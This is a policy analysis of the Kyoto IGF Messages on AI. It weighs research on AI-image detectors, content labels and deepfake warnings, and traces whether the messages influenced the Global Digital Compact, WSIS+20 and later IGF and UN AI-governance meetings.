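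General-purpose AI models such as Gemini and Kimi did better than specialised tools. On average, the eight general models tested caught 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. The ten detectors that judge images on visual features alone caught 28% and wrongly flagged 12%. One advantage of the general models is that they can use information about events. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The general models ran with extended reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more of it.

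They also seem to rely on clues outside the picture. Yu and colleagues compared results for 126 of the AI images in their original files, often whole social media posts, and after cropping to the picture alone. GPT-5.6-sol detected 62% of these images in the original files and 34% after cropping, which suggests that captions and visible marks had helped it detect some of them.

Small edits are a particular problem because almost everything else in the picture is genuine. In one case in the collection, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. The collection includes only images whose origin someone could document, so error rates for everyday images may differ.

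Older tests make detectors look better than this. One visual detector averaged 95% on eight earlier benchmarks, on a measure where guessing gives 50%, but scored only 61% on the circulating images. Other researchers have found similar drops:

- In *REALIS* (2026), a detector called RINE scored 97% on a standard collection and 44% on harder, distorted images. The measure is the chance that a detector gives a random AI image a higher score than a random real one, so 44% is slightly worse than tossing a coin.
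- Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60% on the same measure. Ordinary JPEG compression could make the results significantly worse.
- *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an earlier test on deepfakes from social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

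These results support the call for better detection technology. They give weaker support to the promise that detection will reduce harm, because all four studies measure accuracy and none measures harm. Whether detection reduces harm depends on what people do with the flags. A fact-checker can use a mediocre detector to choose which images to examine first, and a false alarm then wastes only a little time. A platform that automatically labels every flagged image would falsely label 490 real photographs in the example above.

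### What labels do

Governments have made labelling a legal duty since the Kyoto forum. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties phased in over time. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) quotes a passage of the Act that requires those who use an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. China has issued labelling rules that cover AI providers and the platforms where people share content.

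Labels on AI-generated media make people more sceptical. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 in which 7,579 Americans each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and did not significantly change people's willingness to share the post. A label describing the image as manipulated reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

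Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any increase in scepticism counted as an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed a harder test, asking 1,354 people in the EU and the United States to judge true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with ordinary photographs. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the images were labelled (84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% without a label). But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that a claim was true.

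Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their score fell from 0.47 to 0.41, on a scale where zero means no ability. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what the message's claim about informed choices would predict. About three quarters of the participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

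Labels on text also have limited effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article on universal basic income. Attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label naming an AI model or a human expert as the author, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

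Explicit warnings about deepfakes have a larger effect. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, with a total of 673 participants, people watched a video of a fictional person confessing to a crime or, in the third experiment, to a moral lapse. In the second experiment, 86% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the man guilty based on the video, compared with 47% of those who were told beforehand that it was a deepfake. About half of the viewers who accepted that they had watched a fake still relied on it. The groups were small, and because the scenario was fictional, some participants may have been playing along.

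The same experiment also suggests how a detector's false alarms could lead people to discount real videos. Some participants watched a real video of the confession with a warning that wrongly called it a deepfake. Of these, 66% judged the man guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who saw it without a warning.

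## The formal weight of the messages and their influence since 2023

The IGF Secretariat compiled the Kyoto IGF Messages, took public comments on a draft and published the result. The messages are not binding, and no group adopted them. There is little evidence that they have changed anyone's policy since. The Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that the forum's organisers hoped to inform, does not cite them, and its main decisions on AI probably came from other sources.

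### A summary that nobody adopted

The table compares the messages with the kinds of document that readers might mistake them for.

| Document | Who adopts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, usually by signing and ratifying it | The states that have joined it |
| UN General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by vote or consensus | In general no state, though it can direct the UN's own staff and budget |
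| Negotiated declaration | The governments or delegates who agreed on the wording | Nobody in law, though others can hold its authors to their word |
| Formal recommendation | A body with the authority to make one, under its own rules | Nobody, though the rules may require a reply |
| Kyoto IGF Messages | Nobody | Nobody |

The IGF has the authority to make recommendations under the Tunis Agenda, which governments agreed on in 2005 at the end of the World Summit on the Information Society. Paragraph 72 gives the forum twelve functions. One is to identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The paragraph does not specify when a recommendation is appropriate or who at the forum would approve it. Paragraph 77 gives the IGF "no oversight function" and describes it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and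 non-binding process", so even a formal IGF recommendation would only be advice.

These limits were deliberate, according to BTW Media's trade press article *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide*. In September 2005, the chair of the negotiations circulated a paper with separate sections on a discussion forum and an intergovernmental council, which could have had oversight powers. The final text kept the forum and dropped the council.

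The disclaimer in the text published by the IGF calls the Kyoto document "a summary of points raised", not a recommendation. This is closer to another of the forum's twelve functions, publishing its proceedings. The disclaimer adds that the views in the document do not necessarily reflect those of the UN Secretariat, even though the staff who edited the messages work for a department of that Secretariat. The participants did not approve the text either, so the "we" in a message that begins "We need" does not refer to any identifiable group.

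The parliamentarians who met in Kyoto produced a very different text. More than 70 of them, from 38 countries, the European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament, took part in the forum's parliamentary track. Their statement, which the IGF printed in its summary report, begins "We, parliamentarians taking part". It doesn't bind any parliament, and the printed version has no list of names or account of how they agreed on it. But readers can tell whose views it contains and who several of its requests are addressed to. For example, the parliamentarians ask the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, to support a global dialogue among parliamentarians on regulating AI.

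The statement also makes specific points about AI that the AI theme does not include. It calls for human control in the design and use of AI, high-quality local data for regions that AI systems serve badly, and "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which to develop and test legislation. It also names and welcomes the EU's AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating at the time.

### Why the IGF began issuing messages

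The IGF issued its first messages in Geneva in 2017, eleven years after its first meeting. Before that, its main records were transcripts, session reports and a summary by the chair, and few officials outside the forum had time to read them.

Calls for more usable outcomes from the forum had been growing for years. Its original five-year mandate was renewed by the General Assembly for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, according to the Internet Governance Forum. A UN working group on improving the IGF sought views through the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Questionnaire on improvements to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF)*. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, replied that the forum had mostly kept to the part of its mandate that covers its structure and limits. In 2012, the working group recommended that the forum's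 outcome documents include messages showing where opinions converged and diverged.

None of the 15 messages in the AI theme reports a disagreement. Speakers in Kyoto did differ on matters such as industry self-regulation, and a binding agreement would have divided them further. The format allows messages to record disagreement, as one in the cybersecurity theme does when it describes conflicting views of encryption.

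### The case for influence

To argue that the messages shaped policy, one would need to show that decision-makers read them, that later texts used their content, and that those texts would have been different without the messages.

There is little evidence about who read the messages. The IGF describes them as an overview "for decision-makers", but this shows only who the intended readers were. Eighteen ministers and vice-ministers took part in the high-level sessions, though that does not show that they later read the messages. The best evidence is that the ITU circulated the summary report to one of its working groups, which made the messages available to at least some government delegates, although they may not have read them.

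The IGF expected the messages to inform the preparation of the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, eight months after the final messages came out. Some of the compact's provisions on AI resemble the messages. It calls on technology companies to counter harm from AI-generated content, with labelling as one possible measure, and supports partnerships to build AI skills in developing countries. It also provides for two new institutions, an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

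The messages never mention a scientific panel. The AI theme calls for dialogues that are "open to all", and a message under cybersecurity suggests that the UN provide a platform for discussing emerging technologies, which is fairly close to the global dialogue. The panel is much more likely to have come from the advisory body on AI that the Secretary-General appointed in October 2023 than from the messages. That body existed to advise the UN on AI governance, and its interim report that December discussed regular scientific assessment of AI.

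The Compact recognises the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, but it does not cite the Kyoto messages. UN texts sometimes cite non-binding documents of this kind. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments took note of the NETmundial+10 guidelines, which came from a multistakeholder meeting in 2024. The resolution's long passage on the IGF does not mention the forum's messages.

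### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The Compact would probably resemble the messages even if none of its drafters had read them. The IGF hoped to inform the Compact, and it states that its 2023 themes reflected the priorities the Secretary-General had set for the agreement. Those priorities already included the governance of AI, as the parliamentarians noted in their statement.

Much of the wording was also in wide use before Kyoto. The messages under the AI theme call for respect for "human rights, democratic values and the rule of law", three ideas that the OECD's AI principles had already combined in 2019. The phrase was so common that it could have reached the Compact from dozens of documents.

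Stronger evidence would be a long run of distinctive shared words, like the 28 words that the AI theme shares with Workshop 57's takeaway, or a draft of the Compact that changed soon after the messages appeared. A negotiator's account of using the messages would be better still. A diplomat may also have heard a useful point in Kyoto and later repeated it in the negotiations in New York. In that case, the forum would have influenced the negotiations, and the messages would only be a record of the same discussion.

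The G7 code of conduct is an even weaker case of influence. The G7 published it on 30 October 2023, more than two months before the final messages came out, so the final messages cannot have influenced it. The draft messages were already online, but the G7's work on the code was well advanced by the time they appeared. The messages under the AI theme praise the progress of the Hiroshima AI Process, so the visible influence runs from the G7 to the messages.

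### The argument over non-binding outcomes

Some pressure for firmer results comes from inside the IGF. Vint Cerf, the chair of its Leadership Panel, told the Kyoto meeting that participants had described the internet they wanted but "we won't get it unless we figure out how to get there". He wanted the Riyadh meeting and later ones to produce a plan for getting there. More recently, CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* identified greater relevance and impact as the forum's next challenge.

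A BTW Media article defends the forum's non-binding design but criticises its results. It argues that people can explore ideas there without committing their governments or companies, which may make them more candid and reveal problems earlier. But because nobody has to pay to carry out the recommendations, participants have little reason to make them precise. The article proposes keeping recommendations non-binding but having each one state the problem, the evidence, the requested action, the remaining uncertainty and the body that could lawfully act. The AI messages do badly by this standard, since none cites evidence and few specify who should act.

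Defenders of open discussion can also point out that if outcomes were binding, governments would want to negotiate every sentence and would probably limit the role of other participants. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Kyoto meeting that cooperation among the different groups had proved "remarkably resilient" despite geopolitical tension. Cooperation might have been less resilient in a forum that had to settle its members' disputes in writing.

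This is a good argument against binding outcomes, but it doesn't justify vague ones. The parliamentarians' statement was also non-binding, yet it named instruments and addressees. Several Kyoto sessions also made specific proposals, including the global AI literacy initiative, which was cut in editing.

Other writers have obscured the status of the messages from later forums. The Chronicle's *IGF 2024 Concludes with a Call for Bold Multistakeholder Action*, a newspaper report, described the messages from Riyadh as "actionable policy recommendations", and IISD said they offered recommendations to guide policymaking. The Riyadh document's stated purpose is only to "capture views expressed" at the meeting.

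### The messages from Riyadh and Lillestrøm

The 2024 forum took place in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December. The Secretariat based the Internet Governance Forum's *Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024) on takeaways, calls to action, and reports from national and regional forums. It published the draft on the last day of the meeting. The document has nine messages under the heading "Governing artificial intelligence", though one is mainly about digital identity.

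Several of the nine repeat points from Kyoto, including respect for human rights, clear responsibilities across the life of an AI system, and the danger of fragmented rules. They also differ in some ways:

- The Kyoto text called regulation necessary. The Riyadh text adds that "overregulation can hinder AI's potential", while rejecting any compromise on ethical standards, bias or privacy.
- One Riyadh message claims that open-source development combined with regulation helps to prevent AI monopolies. This is more specific than anything on competition in the Kyoto AI theme, but it comes without evidence, and regulation can also favour large companies that can afford to comply.
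- The Riyadh message on generative AI warns that people find it harder to tell AI-made content from human work and calls for accountability and transparency. None of the nine messages calls for labels or detection technology.
- Another message wants future technologists to learn about AI fairness as part of their courses. This recovers a small part of the education proposals that the Kyoto editors had left out.

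The nine messages do not mention the Kyoto messages or report what happened to them. The Kyoto messages on AI called for tracking the effects of AI policies "already agreed", and the IGF could usefully have tracked the effects of its own messages too.

The messages from the forum's 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, draw on 262 sessions and are available in six languages, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 outputs* (2025). The Internet Governance Forum's *Lillestrøm IGF Messages* (2025) tag themes with the numbers of related objectives in the Global Digital Compact and other UN agreements. The theme on digital trust, for example, is tagged with the Compact's objective on AI. The tags should help officials find relevant material, but they link the messages to goals that governments have already set and can't show whether anyone used the messages. On AI, CADE's *The Internet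 Governance Forum (IGF) 2025 Summary Report* (2025) highlights warnings about surveillance, bias and lack of transparency.

There are no messages from 2026 yet. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* lists the next meeting for 14 to 18 December in Nairobi, with the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence".

### What WSIS+20 changed

The General Assembly completed WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, in December 2025. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that governments adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December, after the final negotiations had narrowed to a few long-standing disputes. The outcome left some of the issues unresolved.

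The resolution made the IGF a permanent UN forum. The General Assembly also asked it to report its outcomes to relevant UN bodies, and asked those bodies to take the outcomes into account. This gives future messages a formal route to some of their intended readers. But BTW Media's *A permanent IGF is still a forum* points out that a UN body can take an outcome into account and still decide not to implement it. The request also does not cover national governments or AI companies.

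The closest match between the Kyoto document and the resolution concerns the IGF's resources, not AI. A message under the digital governance theme said the IGF needed "adequate funding and resources", and the Assembly decided that it should have "appropriate staffing and resources". The forum had an obvious interest in asking for money, and others had asked on its behalf, so even this match is weak evidence that the message had influence. The resolution invites the Secretary-General to propose a way of funding the forum sustainably, but does not set an amount.

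Governments can also use a negotiated resolution to assign work to a specific body. The AI theme had called for more expertise in AI without saying who should provide it. In the resolution, the Assembly asked a named UN working group to map existing UN training, fill gaps through measures such as a fellowship for government officials, and report to the first global dialogue on AI in 2026. The resolution does not oblige any state to train anyone, but the working group's actions can be checked against what the Assembly asked.

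### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The scientific panel presented a report there that its 40 members had written in three months, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, an article by 王 and 陈 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Song Haitao, a panel member, said countries in the Global South generally lacked the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their security and set standards. General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock cited reports that 99% of deepfake content is sexual and that 96% of it targets women and girls. The Kyoto messages had discussed deepfakes mainly as a threat to truth and elections.

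On paper, the two institutions come close to the balance that the first Kyoto message on global cooperation called for, since the panel is a selected group of experts and the dialogue is a broader meeting. The dialogue's mandate covers "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which is narrower than "open to all" because someone has to decide who is relevant. Civil society had a place in Geneva, where Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) gave a keynote speech during the high-level governmental segment (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). However, a speaking slot does not give civil society a say in any agreement that governments might later negotiate.

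王 and 陈 report that participants in Geneva also called for a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The Kyoto messages had contained almost the same request nearly three years earlier. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.
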